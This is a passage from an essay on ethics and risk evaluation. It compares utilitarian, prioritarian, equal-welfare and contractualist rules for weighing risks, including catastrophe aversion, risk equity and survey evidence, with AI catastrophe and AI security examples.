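Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give two answers. First, the men's preferences are poorly informed, so it is unclear that deferring to them promotes the men's autonomy. Second, autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine is Teresa's, so she takes nothing from the men by giving them the equal one.

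The answer about information is weak when nobody can obtain the information. Adults take out mortgages and agree to surgery without knowing how things will turn out, and respecting their autonomy means letting them. The answer is much stronger when the parties agree because their beliefs conflict. If each of the two countries is 80% sure that it will win the industry, each expects 85 from the release, but they can't both be right. Economists already give such agreement little weight. Fleurbaey goes further and discounts agreement even when everyone has the same accurate probabilities, because the parties would disagree if they had full information.

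The answer about rights applies well to a developer. Consent from both countries might permit the developer to release the system, but it wouldn't oblige it to. A government that banned a release that everyone affected had agreed to would need a better justification, because it would be stopping other people from acting on their agreement. It could say it was acting for the country that will lose, but that country agreed to the release too.

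In 2009, a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although routine screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that a doctor shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is bad for her on balance. But they argue that officials, who are also responsible for distributive justice, could have reason to move money from services with small benefits for every woman into making screening less burdensome, even if that slightly worsened every woman's prospects. This seems right about budgets, where officials have to choose between claims anyway, but it is less clear that the argument would justify stopping women from arranging their own care.

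### Whether the dead should count

A strange consequence of the equal-welfare rule is that someone whose well-being is the same under every option can still change the ranking. Under the utilitarian, ex ante and additive rules, the analyst can ignore such a person.

Suppose that Carl can have a well-being of 40 for sure or an even chance of 70 or 25. If only Carl counts, he should take the gamble, because its expected value is 47.5. Now suppose we also count one dead ancestor and set γ at 2. If the ancestor's lifetime well-being was 80, the gamble is still better, with an expected e of 56.4 against 53.3. If it was 10, the sure 40 is narrowly better, at 16.0 against 15.9. So what Carl should do depends on how well a dead person's life went, which he cannot affect.

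The number of dead people also matters. When the people affected are a small part of everyone counted, what happens to them changes e so little that the equal-welfare rule ranks options almost exactly as the additive rule does. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have been born, so the living are only about 7% of the total. Counting the dead therefore brings back the disregard for shared prospects that the equal-welfare rule was designed to avoid. Suppose a gamble would put all the living at 100 or all of them at 25, with equal odds. Without the dead, it is worth an expected 62.5 and beats a sure 60. With the dead included at γ = 1, it is only about as good as a sure 51 for each living person, so the sure 60 is better.

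Leaving the dead out creates a different problem. The ranking of plans for the future would then depend on when someone ranks them, because people who count today would stop counting once they die.

Fleurbaey shows that no choice of formula can remove the difficulty entirely. Take three plans for Ann and Bob, judged at γ = 1.

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | Ann 60, Bob 60 | Ann 60, Bob 60 |
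| Ann gambles alone | Ann 101, Bob 60 | Ann 21, Bob 60 |
| Shared gamble | Ann 79.5, Bob 79.5 | Ann 39.5, Bob 39.5 |

If we can ignore Bob when he isn't affected, Ann's gamble is better than no gamble, because she expects 61. No gamble is better than the shared gamble, from which both expect only 59.5, so Ann's gamble should be better than the shared one. But the shared gamble has a higher e on both heads (79.5 against about 77.9) and tails (39.5 against about 35.5), so by dominance it should be better. Fleurbaey proves that if a rule satisfies dominance and respects the prospects of any subgroup that shares a risk while everyone else faces none, it must essentially rank options by a weighted sum of expected well-being. He calls this a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

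Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, impose a weaker requirement, that the ranking not depend on the well-being of the dead. They prove that an equal-welfare rule meets this condition only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. In the version with γ = 1, for example, e is a product, and the ancestor's well-being enters it as the same factor under every option. Changing that factor therefore can't change Carl's ranking, although adding more ancestors still could.

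According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, the multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's well-being stays within certain limits. Measuring well-being from a higher floor makes the product more averse to inequality. With a floor of 20, for example, Ann and Bob's toss has an equal-welfare equivalent of 20 + √(80 × 5) = 40 instead of 50. But the formula then cannot be applied to lives below 20, and an AI catastrophe could produce many of them.

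Fleurbaey offers several reasons to worry less about the dead. It may be reasonable to care about inequality between generations, and a rule that discourages risks of falling below one's ancestors resembles familiar ideas of sustainability. This defence works for the rank-weighted versions, under which people who are sure to stay above their ancestors may take any gamble that improves their prospects. It doesn't work for Carl, who would stay above an ancestor at 10 whatever happened but must still choose the safe option.

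He also argues that leaving out the dead would cause little inconsistency in practice, because few decisions concern only people who are not yet born. Ranking a risky plan below a safe one is not a reason to prohibit it if the only way to stop people from taking the risk would make them miserable. Leaving out the dead is probably harmless for a decision about a single AI system within a few years, but the choice needs a justification for plans that span generations.

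### People with different attitudes to risk

So far, we have used the same numbers to compare people with one another and to judge each person's gambles. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that using different numbers for these two purposes causes problems even for a single person.

They consider three principles for judging how well off someone is. The first is dominance, which applies as before. The second is that when comparing gambles for one person, the assessment should follow that person's own preferences. The third is that attitudes to risk should not matter when there is no risk, so two people with the same secure income who differ only in how cautious they are count as equally well off. Many methods in economics assume this last principle, because they compare people's situations without taking account of people's attitudes to risk.

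The three are incompatible, as a small example shows. A cautious person, whose utility is the square root of income, and a risk-neutral person, whose utility is income itself, each face an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000. Whatever happens, they will have the same income and be equally well off, so by dominance they are equally well off now. They would also be equally well off if each had a sure $22,500. The cautious person finds the gamble and the sure $22,500 equally good, so the risk-neutral person must too. But the risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, because its expected value is $25,000.

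Giving up dominance would mean rating each gamble by the sure income that the person finds equally good. The cautious person's gamble then counts as $22,500. A risk-neutral person who faces $9,000 or $37,000 counts as better off, at $23,000, despite having less money in either case. Fleurbaey and Zuber imagine an education programme that makes future people less cautious at a cost they must bear themselves. By this measure the programme could be an improvement, even though everyone knows in advance that it will leave them poorer. A later government would have reason to cancel it.

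They consider two other solutions more reasonable. One is to let attitudes to risk affect comparisons between people even when there is no risk, treating caution as a burden that makes a person somewhat worse off at any income. The other is to judge everybody's gambles with a common utility function that society considers reasonable, even if it doesn't match how cautious each person is. But the first implies that a nervous person with a secure income is worse off than a calm neighbour with the same income, and the second can greatly overrate a gamble that a cautious person dreads.

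The puzzle also limits the equal-welfare rule. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber combined the rule with people's own attitudes to risk. They replaced each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone is equally well off, then applied each person's utility function to the result. This method takes the population and its preferences as fixed, and in the later paper they acknowledge that their new result seriously undermines it when either changes. An analyst can still use the rule for people alive today, but must choose one of the ways to resolve the puzzle before applying it to later generations, whose attitudes to risk nobody knows.

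## Equal risk and the avoidance of large disasters

Under the equal-welfare rule, the same individual risks can be better or worse depending on whether people would die separately or all at once. Safety researchers have studied this question through two preferences, risk equity (spreading risk evenly) and catastrophe aversion (avoiding many deaths at once). Both sound reasonable, but they often conflict.

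Intuitions about people dying together depend on the case. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) begins with two examples from air travel. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, because one crash could kill them both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should share a plane if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they split up, and if they fly together there will almost certainly be no bereaved survivors.

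In both examples, the reason is the effect on the people left behind. If an analyst includes those effects in the survivors' well-being, even the utilitarian rule covers them. The same is true of part of the case for preventing huge disasters first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the certain death of 200 people with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give the second problem priority, because losing two thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people. Much of that extra harm would presumably fall on survivors without hospitals, food supplies or a government. Catastrophe aversion in the strict sense is a preference that remains after the analyst has counted all of these effects.

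### Why equal risks make large death tolls more likely

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that risk equity and catastrophe aversion conflict when people's risks are independent. Suppose two people face 1% and 3% risks of death, and a policy equalizes them at 2%. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.04. The chance that both die rises from 0.03% to 0.04%, the chance that neither dies rises from 96.03% to 96.04%, and the chance of exactly one death falls. Anyone averse to catastrophe must therefore prefer the original risks.

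The general result follows from the variance of the number of deaths, which measures how widely it spreads around its average. A person with a risk p contributes p(1 − p), and for independent risks the contributions add up:

variance = p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ) = (p₁ + … + pₙ) − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The first bracket is the expected number of deaths, which is fixed. The sum of squares in the second bracket is smallest when everyone has the same risk, so equal risk gives the largest variance.

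Keeney concluded that someone who judges options only by the number of deaths, and who wants risks to be equal, must be willing to gamble with lives. Such a person would choose an even chance of two deaths or none over one certain death. A catastrophe-averse person would choose the one certain death. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney explains why equity matters for projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk while others get the benefits.

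In the fictional example, risk equity favours option 2, which leaves the two groups' risks closer together. If deaths are independent, catastrophe aversion favours option 1, which protects the people who were already safer.

However, the difference in spread is tiny. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1,706 deaths under option 1 and 1,718 under option 2, with 3 million expected deaths under both. Hardly anyone would accept a less equal distribution of risk to reduce the spread by so little. If B's 3% risk under option 1 were instead a 3% chance that all 100 million people died together, the standard deviation would be about 17 million. In a large population, whether the deaths have a common cause affects the spread far more than whether the risks are equal.

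### One expected death among 100 people

A smaller example shows how the rules treat deaths that share a common cause. Each of 100 people has a lifetime well-being of 80 if they live and 40 if they die. In case a, one named person is certain to die. In case b, each person runs an independent 1% risk of death. In case c, there is a 1% chance that a disaster kills everyone. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, but the variance is 0 in case a, 0.99 in case b and 99 in case c.

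For each rule, the table shows the level of well-being that, if everyone had it for certain, the rule would treat as equally good as the case. The prioritarian and equal-welfare figures use γ = 1. The rule in the last row takes the logarithm of average well-being in each outcome and averages over the outcomes, which makes it catastrophe-averse.

| Rule | Case a | Case b | Case c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
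| Utilitarian | 79.600 | 79.600 | 79.600 | All tie |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 79.447 | 79.600 | 79.600 | b and c tie, above a |
| Additive ex post prioritarian | 79.447 | 79.447 | 79.447 | All tie |
| Equal-welfare | 79.447 | 79.449 | 79.600 | c, then b, then a |
| Catastrophe-averse | 79.600 | 79.599 | 79.447 | a, then b, then c |

Ex ante prioritarianism penalises case a because the named person has a terrible prospect. If the victim were drawn by lot, everyone would have a 1% risk and all three cases would tie. The additive rule gives each death the same weight regardless of who else dies, so only the expected number of deaths matters here.

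The equal-welfare rule favours case c because a disaster that kills everyone leaves no inequality. Either everyone ends up at 80 or everyone ends up at 40, so the expected value is 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 40 = 79.6, as under the utilitarian rule. In case a, 99 people always end up twice as well off as the victim, and the rule deducts about 0.15 units for this inequality. Each additional death also lowers the equal-welfare equivalent by less than the one before. The first lowers it by 0.55 units and the hundredth by only 0.28, because it leaves no one better off than the dead. Case b ranks slightly above case a for the same reason, since it has a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more.

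The preference for a shared disaster is fairly strong. Under the equal-welfare rule at γ = 1, case c would rank above case a until the probability of the disaster reached about 1.38%, where the two would tie. At γ = 2, they would tie at 1.98%, or almost two expected deaths in case c against one in case a.

Chew and Sagi, whose work is discussed in Bovens (2014), *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, also rank shared outcomes above a fair lottery and the lottery above certain favouritism. In their example, a mother who can't divide something equally between her two children would rather both got it or both went without, because that avoids envy and conflict. This reason doesn't apply to deaths, since the dead can't feel envy. Anyone who ranks case c first must believe that the inequality between the living and the dead is bad in itself.

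Harsanyi's theorem might suggest that any rule sensitive to such inequality must clash with people's own prospects. But Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, found more room for agreement when the only possible outcomes are life and death. Take two people at 80 if alive and 40 if dead, with independent risks p₁ and p₂. At γ = 1, the expected equal-welfare equivalent is

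80 − 23.43 × (p₁ + p₂) + 6.86 × p₁ × p₂

Lowering either risk raises this number, so the rule agrees with the ex ante Pareto principle. With the total risk fixed, the product p₁ × p₂ is largest when the risks are equal, so the rule also favours risk equity.

The agreement disappears once deaths can have a common cause. If the 100 people chose between independent risks of 1% and a shared disaster with a probability of 1.2%, all of them would choose the independent risks. The equal-welfare rule ranks the shared disaster higher, with a score of 79.52 against 79.449 for the independent risks.

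### Extinction when only present people count

AI could kill 8 million people in scattered accidents and attacks, or create a 0.1% chance that all 8 billion people die. The expected number of deaths is the same. If everyone has the levels of well-being in the 100-person case, the equal-welfare rule at γ = 1 prioritizes preventing the scattered deaths. The extinction risk would have to be about 0.14%, or 11 million expected deaths, for removing it to be equally valuable.

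People's lives are already unequal, so extinction would not make everyone's lifetime well-being the same. This doesn't change the result at γ = 1 if death reduces everyone's lifetime well-being by the same proportion, as it does for groups A and B. But the result depends on leaving out past generations. If they are included and the living make up only 7% of the people counted, the advantage of a shared disaster shrinks from nearly 40% to about 2%.

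In the 100-person case, the equal-welfare rule and utilitarianism assign the same loss to a 1% risk of everyone dying, but the equal-welfare rule assigns a larger loss to deaths that leave others alive. With a fixed budget, the equal-welfare rule therefore moves money away from preventing extinction, even though it does not treat extinction as less bad than utilitarianism does. The comparison also counts only people alive today, so it leaves out the loss of future generations, which scattered deaths would not cause.

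Many people would see this ranking as a reason to reject the rule. A defender can reply that nobody is treated worse than anybody else when all share the same fate, and that unequal deaths involve an extra injustice. That reply is more persuasive for a small group than for humanity. In the 100-person case, the rest of the world survives, so the example omits most of what people fear about extinction.

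A policy analyst can also set aversion to inequality within each outcome separately from aversion to outcomes that are bad for everyone, as in *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014). The analyst could calculate the equal-welfare equivalent for each outcome and apply a second curved function to it before averaging. At γ = 1, if that second function is a logarithm, the two attitudes cancel exactly and the three cases tie, as under the additive rule. With a more strongly curved function, the shared disaster ranks last.

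Bovens argues that the choice should depend on what people stand to lose. If a contaminated food could kill everyone who ate it, avoiding a mass death might matter most. If the worst outcome were ruinous medical bills, inequality between the people who faced them and everyone else might matter more. The same analyst could therefore be most concerned with catastrophe when AI threatens lives and with inequality when it threatens incomes.

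### When one person's risk depends on another's

Keeney assumed independent risks, but people who rely on the same hospital or software may die from the same failure. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, asked whether his conflict survives in such cases. For two people, the chance that both die is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

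where ρ is the correlation between their deaths. It is zero if the risks are independent, positive if the deaths tend to occur together and negative if they tend not to.

In an example adapted from theirs, independent risks of 50% and 25% both become 37.5%. The effect on the number of deaths depends on how the new risks are linked.

| Risks | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|
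| 50% and 25%, independent | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 37.5% each, independent | 14.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| 37.5% each, never together | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 37.5% each, always together | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

As Keeney said, equalising two people's independent risks makes it more likely that both die. But if the change also ensures that they never die together, the distribution becomes both more equal and less catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues prove that the conflict between equalising risks and avoiding catastrophe disappears only if the correlation between the risks falls far enough.

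In larger groups, the correlation between each pair of people doesn't give the analyst enough information. Bernard and colleagues give an example with three people in which every pair is uncorrelated before and after the risks become more equal. The variance rises, but the chance that all three die falls from one in eight to zero, so it is unclear whether the change makes the outcome more catastrophic. If the policy also changes how deaths are linked among people whose individual risks stay the same, that effect can outweigh all the others.

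They give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which might bring bad drivers' accident risk closer to that of good drivers but could fail in every car on the same day because of a software bug. An AI security tool could have the same effect. Suppose two countries have independent 1% and 3% risks of losing their power grids to an attack, and sharing one tool makes each risk 2%. The chance of losing both grids is 0.04% if the tool's failures are independent, but 2%, fifty times as high, if a single flaw would disable it everywhere.

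Such a tool might still be worth sharing. If it lowered each country's risk to 1% or less, neither would be in more danger than before and at least one would be safer. A catastrophe-averse government could object to the shared flaw, but it could also ask for two tools built differently, which would keep most of the protection and make a simultaneous failure less likely.

### Deaths concentrated in one group

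Two options can have the same individual risks and the same number of deaths but distribute the deaths differently across groups. Suppose an attack will kill ten people in two villages of 50. Either five die in each village, or all ten die in one village chosen at random. Each person's risk is 10% in both cases. If the survivors are equally well off, none of the rules in the 100-person table distinguishes between the two cases.

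Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, identified a neglected concern that they called dispersive equity. Peter Fishburn and Rakesh Sarin took it up in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (1991). It concerns how risks and deaths are spread over groups, such as regions or ethnic communities, as well as over individuals. Someone with this concern could prefer five deaths in each village to the same total in one village, both because it is fairer between the villages and because a village that loses a fifth of its people may not recover.

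The group must be one whose survival or fair treatment matters. Schelling wanted family members to share a plane so that they would live or die together. A government might reasonably want the same for families but not for nations, since destroying a nation can also end a language and a way of life.

In the fictional example, the equal-welfare rule at γ = 1 gives option 1 an expected value of 55.98 if the deaths in B are independent, and 56.07 if there is a 3% chance that everyone in B dies at once. The rule therefore ranks the second possibility higher, even though the disaster would leave every member of A four times as well off as every member of B. The formula doesn't account for the victims all belonging to the same group, so an analyst who cares about that would have to add it separately.

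### What people choose in surveys

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even if the small accidents did much more harm in total. Several European countries use safety limits that can reflect this attitude. The limits cap how often accidents with at least a given number of deaths may happen. A neutral limit requires accidents that kill 100 or more people to be 100 times rarer than accidents that kill one or more. A catastrophe-averse limit might require them to be 10,000 times rarer.

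Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that the public is generally catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's deaths. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, which is a preference for the option with the wider spread of possible death tolls. Three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

One of the three results showing aversion comes from *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982). Respondents chose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each member. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, but when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks. The question resembles the choice between cases a and b, except that nobody knows who the victim will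 be. Neither result provides much evidence about case c, because the chance that 100 independent risks all end in death is practically zero.

Keller and Sarin also asked people to imagine 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect them fully. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Ten deaths are expected either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses.

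Rheinberger and Treich count choosing equal doses as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses widen the distribution of deaths. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference that respondents are unlikely to have noticed. Their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly. The study is therefore good evidence that people want equal risks, but very weak evidence that they don't mind disasters.

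In a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people more directly whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Most (67%) thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. Only 23% preferred to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents.

These answers are harder to explain by a wish for equal risks, but they may partly reflect judgements about blame. In a study by Rheinberger, respondents held planners accountable for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. A series of separate accidents suggests that someone failed to learn from the first. If respondents had this in mind, they were condemning the railway's management and cared less about how many people died together.

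Preferences between a certain outcome and a gamble can also reverse with the wording, which makes them a poor basis for a safety rule. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they stated the results as lives saved, 72% of respondents chose to save 200 people for certain. When they stated the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

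### Whether the surveys apply to AI

Most of the studies concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, and extrapolating from them to extinction gives strange results. Rheinberger estimated from choices about road accidents that the badness of d simultaneous deaths grows like d^0.84. On that estimate, an accident that kills 100 people is about as bad as 48 separate deaths, and the deaths of all 8 billion people would be only as bad as 208 million separate deaths. Rheinberger didn't ask participants about disasters anywhere near that large, and few people would endorse the result.

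One proposed explanation for catastrophe acceptance is what psychologists call psychophysical numbing: people become less sensitive to each further death as the number of deaths grows. If this explanation is right, catastrophe acceptance is a bad guide for policy, because it may show only that people can't picture large numbers of victims. Someone who feels the same about 100,000 deaths as about 200,000 hasn't necessarily judged that the second 100,000 lives are worthless.

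The type of hazard seems to matter too. Itaoka and co-authors found catastrophe aversion when they asked people about nuclear accidents. Respondents focused on the number of possible deaths and paid little attention to the probability. Rheinberger found acceptance for road accidents, which are familiar and partly under a driver's control. An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear accident in both respects, so the road studies may underestimate how much people would want to avoid it. Hubert and co-authors also found strong aversion among 22 senior French officials, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties.

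Respondents in these studies also received exact probabilities, which nobody can supply for an AI catastrophe. It is unclear how their answers would change if the odds were unknown. They might concentrate on the worst case, but Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people facing unlikely losses preferred unknown odds to known ones.

The serum study is easier to apply because it is about how to divide a protection too scarce to make everyone safe. A developer that can give a defensive AI tool to only some hospitals at first faces a similar choice. But the islanders all started with the same risk, and each milligram of serum saved as many lives in the north as in the south. Hospitals differ in how exposed they are and how well they can use the tool, so equal access might leave their patients with very unequal risks.

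## Limits on the risk any one person may bear

Most of the rules so far add something up across people, so a small loss to each of many people can outweigh a terrible loss to one. Some philosophers object to this, and instead compare people one at a time and look for the option to which nobody has a very strong objection. Safety regulators often use a simpler rule, which sets a maximum risk that any one person may bear.

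### Comparing complaints one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known theory of this kind, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, so the objections of different people can't be added together. No one can reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

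In Scanlon's main example, a technician in a television transmitter room is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. A rescuer can free him only by interrupting the World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. The combined annoyance of enough viewers would outweigh his pain. Scanlon instead compares the technician's pain with each viewer's loss separately. No viewer loses anything comparable, so the rescuer should free him, however many people are watching. Supporters of this approach say that adding up the annoyance treats the viewers as one being who suffers all of it, when no such being exists.

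In the fictional example, a person's complaint against an option is the expected well-being they lose if the government chooses it over the other one. Each member of B loses 0.2 units under option 1 and each member of A loses 0.4 under option 2, so the strongest complaint is against option 2 and the government should choose option 1. The utilitarian rule gave the same answer, but that answer depended on the size of the groups. If B had 300 million members, option 2 would prevent three times as many deaths as option 1 and add 60 million units of well-being, compared with option 1's 40 million. A strict contractualist would still choose option 1, because each member of A would still lose more than any member of B. If worse-off people's complaints count for more, B's would need double weight to match A's.

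Many contractualists allow complaints to be added together, but only if they are strong enough to be relevant to the complaint on the other side. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of choosing between saving one person from death and saving ten from quadriplegia, where most of us would save the ten. Complaints of 0.2 and 0.4 units are presumably close enough in strength to allow this, so with 300 million people in B, limited adding would favour option 2.

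### Complaints before and after the harm

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists weight each person's complaint by that person's probability of being harmed. Ex post contractualists count the complaint of whoever will end up harmed at or near full strength.

Whether air travel is permissible can depend on the choice between the ex ante and ex post versions. Suppose that debris from planes will occasionally injure someone on the ground who never flies. Before any accident, each person under a flight path has only a remote chance of injury, which is a weaker complaint than a passenger's complaint against losing the chance to fly. But the ex post version prohibits air travel, because someone is almost certain to be hit eventually and that person's injury is worse than anything a passenger would lose.

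James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If people can object to a policy based on its actual outcomes, contractualists will struggle to justify the risks that most public policies create, but if people can object based only on expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. James also gives the example of ambulances, which are allowed to ignore traffic rules although they sometimes kill people. Each of us can accept this because we may need an ambulance one day. Adding up lives would support the same conclusion but isn't needed to reach it. Justifying a risk to each person and adding up lives can give different answers when one group gets the benefit and another bears the risk, as with air travel.

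According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally defended an ex post version of contractualism. Suikkanen prefers a middle position that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), Rüger argues that contractualists should judge ex post because the ex ante version has implications they would find very hard to accept. Rüger returned to the subject in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025).

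In the fictional example, the two versions give the same result. A victim in A whom option 1 would have saved loses 40 units, and a victim in B whom option 2 would have saved loses 20. The ratio is still two to one because each option changes someone's risk by one percentage point.

### One expected death in California

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) compares the versions using four cases, three of them from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In each case, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is about to reach the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. Under the first, Bob Johnson of Florida loses a leg. The second endangers 40 million Californians, with one expected death, and as far as anyone knows each resident's risk is one in 40 million. The table shows which state each version would put at risk.

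| Case | What would happen in California | Ex ante, known individuals | Ex ante, Steuwer's version | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | One person with an undetected genetic predisposition dies | California | Florida | Florida |
| Wheel | A random device kills exactly one person | California | California | Florida |
| Guns | Each person runs a separate risk of one in 40 million | California | California | Probably Florida |
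| Gas | There is a chance of one in 40 million that everyone dies | California | California | California, unless tiny complaints can be added |

In Dust, the person with the predisposition already exists and is certain to die if the government chooses California, though the government doesn't know who it is. Contractualism concerns what one could justify to a person, and Steuwer argues that this doesn't depend on knowing who the person is. He therefore counts that person's complaint at full strength. In Wheel, no one is certain to die until the device has run, and everyone really does have an excellent chance of survival before then. Steuwer calls his view objective ex ante contractualism because it discounts complaints by the actual chances, not by the decision-maker's ignorance.

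The ex post version has more difficulty with Guns. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do, and an 8% chance that at least three do. Steuwer suggests that an ex post contractualist should imagine the worst-off person in each possible outcome, then the second worst-off, and so on, and discount each one's complaint by the chance that the harm doesn't happen. The worst-off Californian's complaint against death is then discounted by 37%, and it probably still outweighs a complaint against losing a leg.

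In Gas, either everyone dies or nobody does, so even the worst-off Californian has only a one in 40 million chance of dying. The ex post version therefore protects people no more than the ex ante version does. Supporters of the ex post version would like to treat all four cases alike, because each death is equally bad however many others die. But they could do so only by adding up 40 million tiny complaints, which they refuse to do for the football viewers. Like the equal-welfare rule, the ex post version gives less priority to preventing a shared disaster than to preventing the same expected number of separate deaths.

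The ex post version also makes the answer depend on who decides. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless officials treat the water with a chemical that gives each of them an independent one in 40 million risk of death. If the state government decides, the chance that someone dies is 63%, and the ex post version may prohibit the treatment. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, so the county may go ahead, as may every other county of that size or smaller. Steuwer finds this absurd, since each resident is in the same position either way.

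### Ten patients or AI security research

Curran applies both versions to a donor who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone in a country of 100 million people. It would save an expected 100 million × 0.0000005 = 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

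Under the ex ante version, each patient has a complaint against near-certain death, which is far stronger than each citizen's complaint against an extra risk of one in two million. Curran argues that limited adding makes no difference, because such small risks are not relevant to a near-certain death. She imagines a man who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He must cross to help, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If he has to accept that risk to save the child, he can't count avoiding it as a reason to leave someone else to die.

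Curran concludes that the donor should help the patients under both versions. Under the ex post version, this is because the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one. Each citizen's complaint must therefore be discounted by 99.99995%, and a donor who treats the patients can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. If the 100 million risks were independent, the ex post version would favour the research, because about 100 people would die without it and 50 with it, and those 50 avoidable deaths would outweigh ten.

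*If contractualism, then AMF*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, similarly argues from the ex ante version that a donor should prefer funding bednets through a malaria charity, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), to funding work against extinction. In one of its examples, Amy has a 50% risk of death within the hour, 200 other people have a 1% risk each, and someone can eliminate either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Eliminating the others' risks would save two expected lives, while eliminating Amy's would save only half of one. But Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's, so she should probably come first.

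For extinction risks, Rethink Priorities cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of one in a million for an asteroid strike and 1 in 30 for the largest human-made threat other than AI. It assumes that efforts to reduce such a risk might lower it by one basis point, which it treats as 1/10,000 of the risk. For the larger threat, that lowers each living person's risk by only 1 in 300,000. But a basis point normally means 0.01 percentage points of the probability itself, which would make the reduction 1 in 10,000.

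The gap also depends on how much a bednet lowers its recipient's risk of death. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this reduction may be fairly small, because most potential recipients would survive anyway. If a thousand nets prevented one death, each would lower its recipient's risk by 1 in 1,000. That is 300 times the smaller figure for extinction work but only ten times the larger one. A factor of ten may not be enough to make the weaker claims of 8 billion people irrelevant.

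Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would come first if the risk to people now alive and the reduction in that risk were both large enough, but doubts that most people should expect them to be. It also considers fates worse than death. Someone whose risk of 50 years of torture can be cut from 0.02% to 0.01% may have a stronger claim than someone whose risk of death can be cut from 20% to 10%. It thinks the relevant probabilities are probably very low in this case too.

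Curran's argument likewise depends on how much a donor can reduce the risk, not on how high the risk already is. She expects the reductions to be tiny because we have little control over the distant future. That reason is weaker when a safeguard protects people this decade. The safeguards in the fictional example reduce each protected person's risk by one percentage point, 20,000 times as much as the research Curran discusses. It is far from clear that a passer-by must accept a 1% risk of death to save a choking child, so complaints of that size might well be relevant and add up.

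This creates a problem for anyone who judges contributions one by one. Twenty thousand donations like the one Curran describes could together pay for a safeguard that lowers everyone's risk by a percentage point. Judged as a single programme, the safeguard might rank above treating 200,000 patients, since it would save a million expected lives. But each donation, judged separately, would rank below treating the ten patients, so the programme would never receive any money.

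### Identified victims and unidentified ones

A common objection to the ex ante version is that it favours people we can identify over larger numbers of people we can't. Suppose the random device in Wheel will kill ten Californians instead of one. Each resident's risk is only one in four million, so under the ex ante version the government should save Bob Johnson's leg and let ten people die.

Steuwer replies that in his version, what matters is whether the victim's fate is already settled, not whether anyone can identify the victim. If some people in group B had the hidden condition described earlier, their complaints would count in full even if no test could find them. He calls such people doomed, in contrast to luckless victims, who had a good chance and lost.

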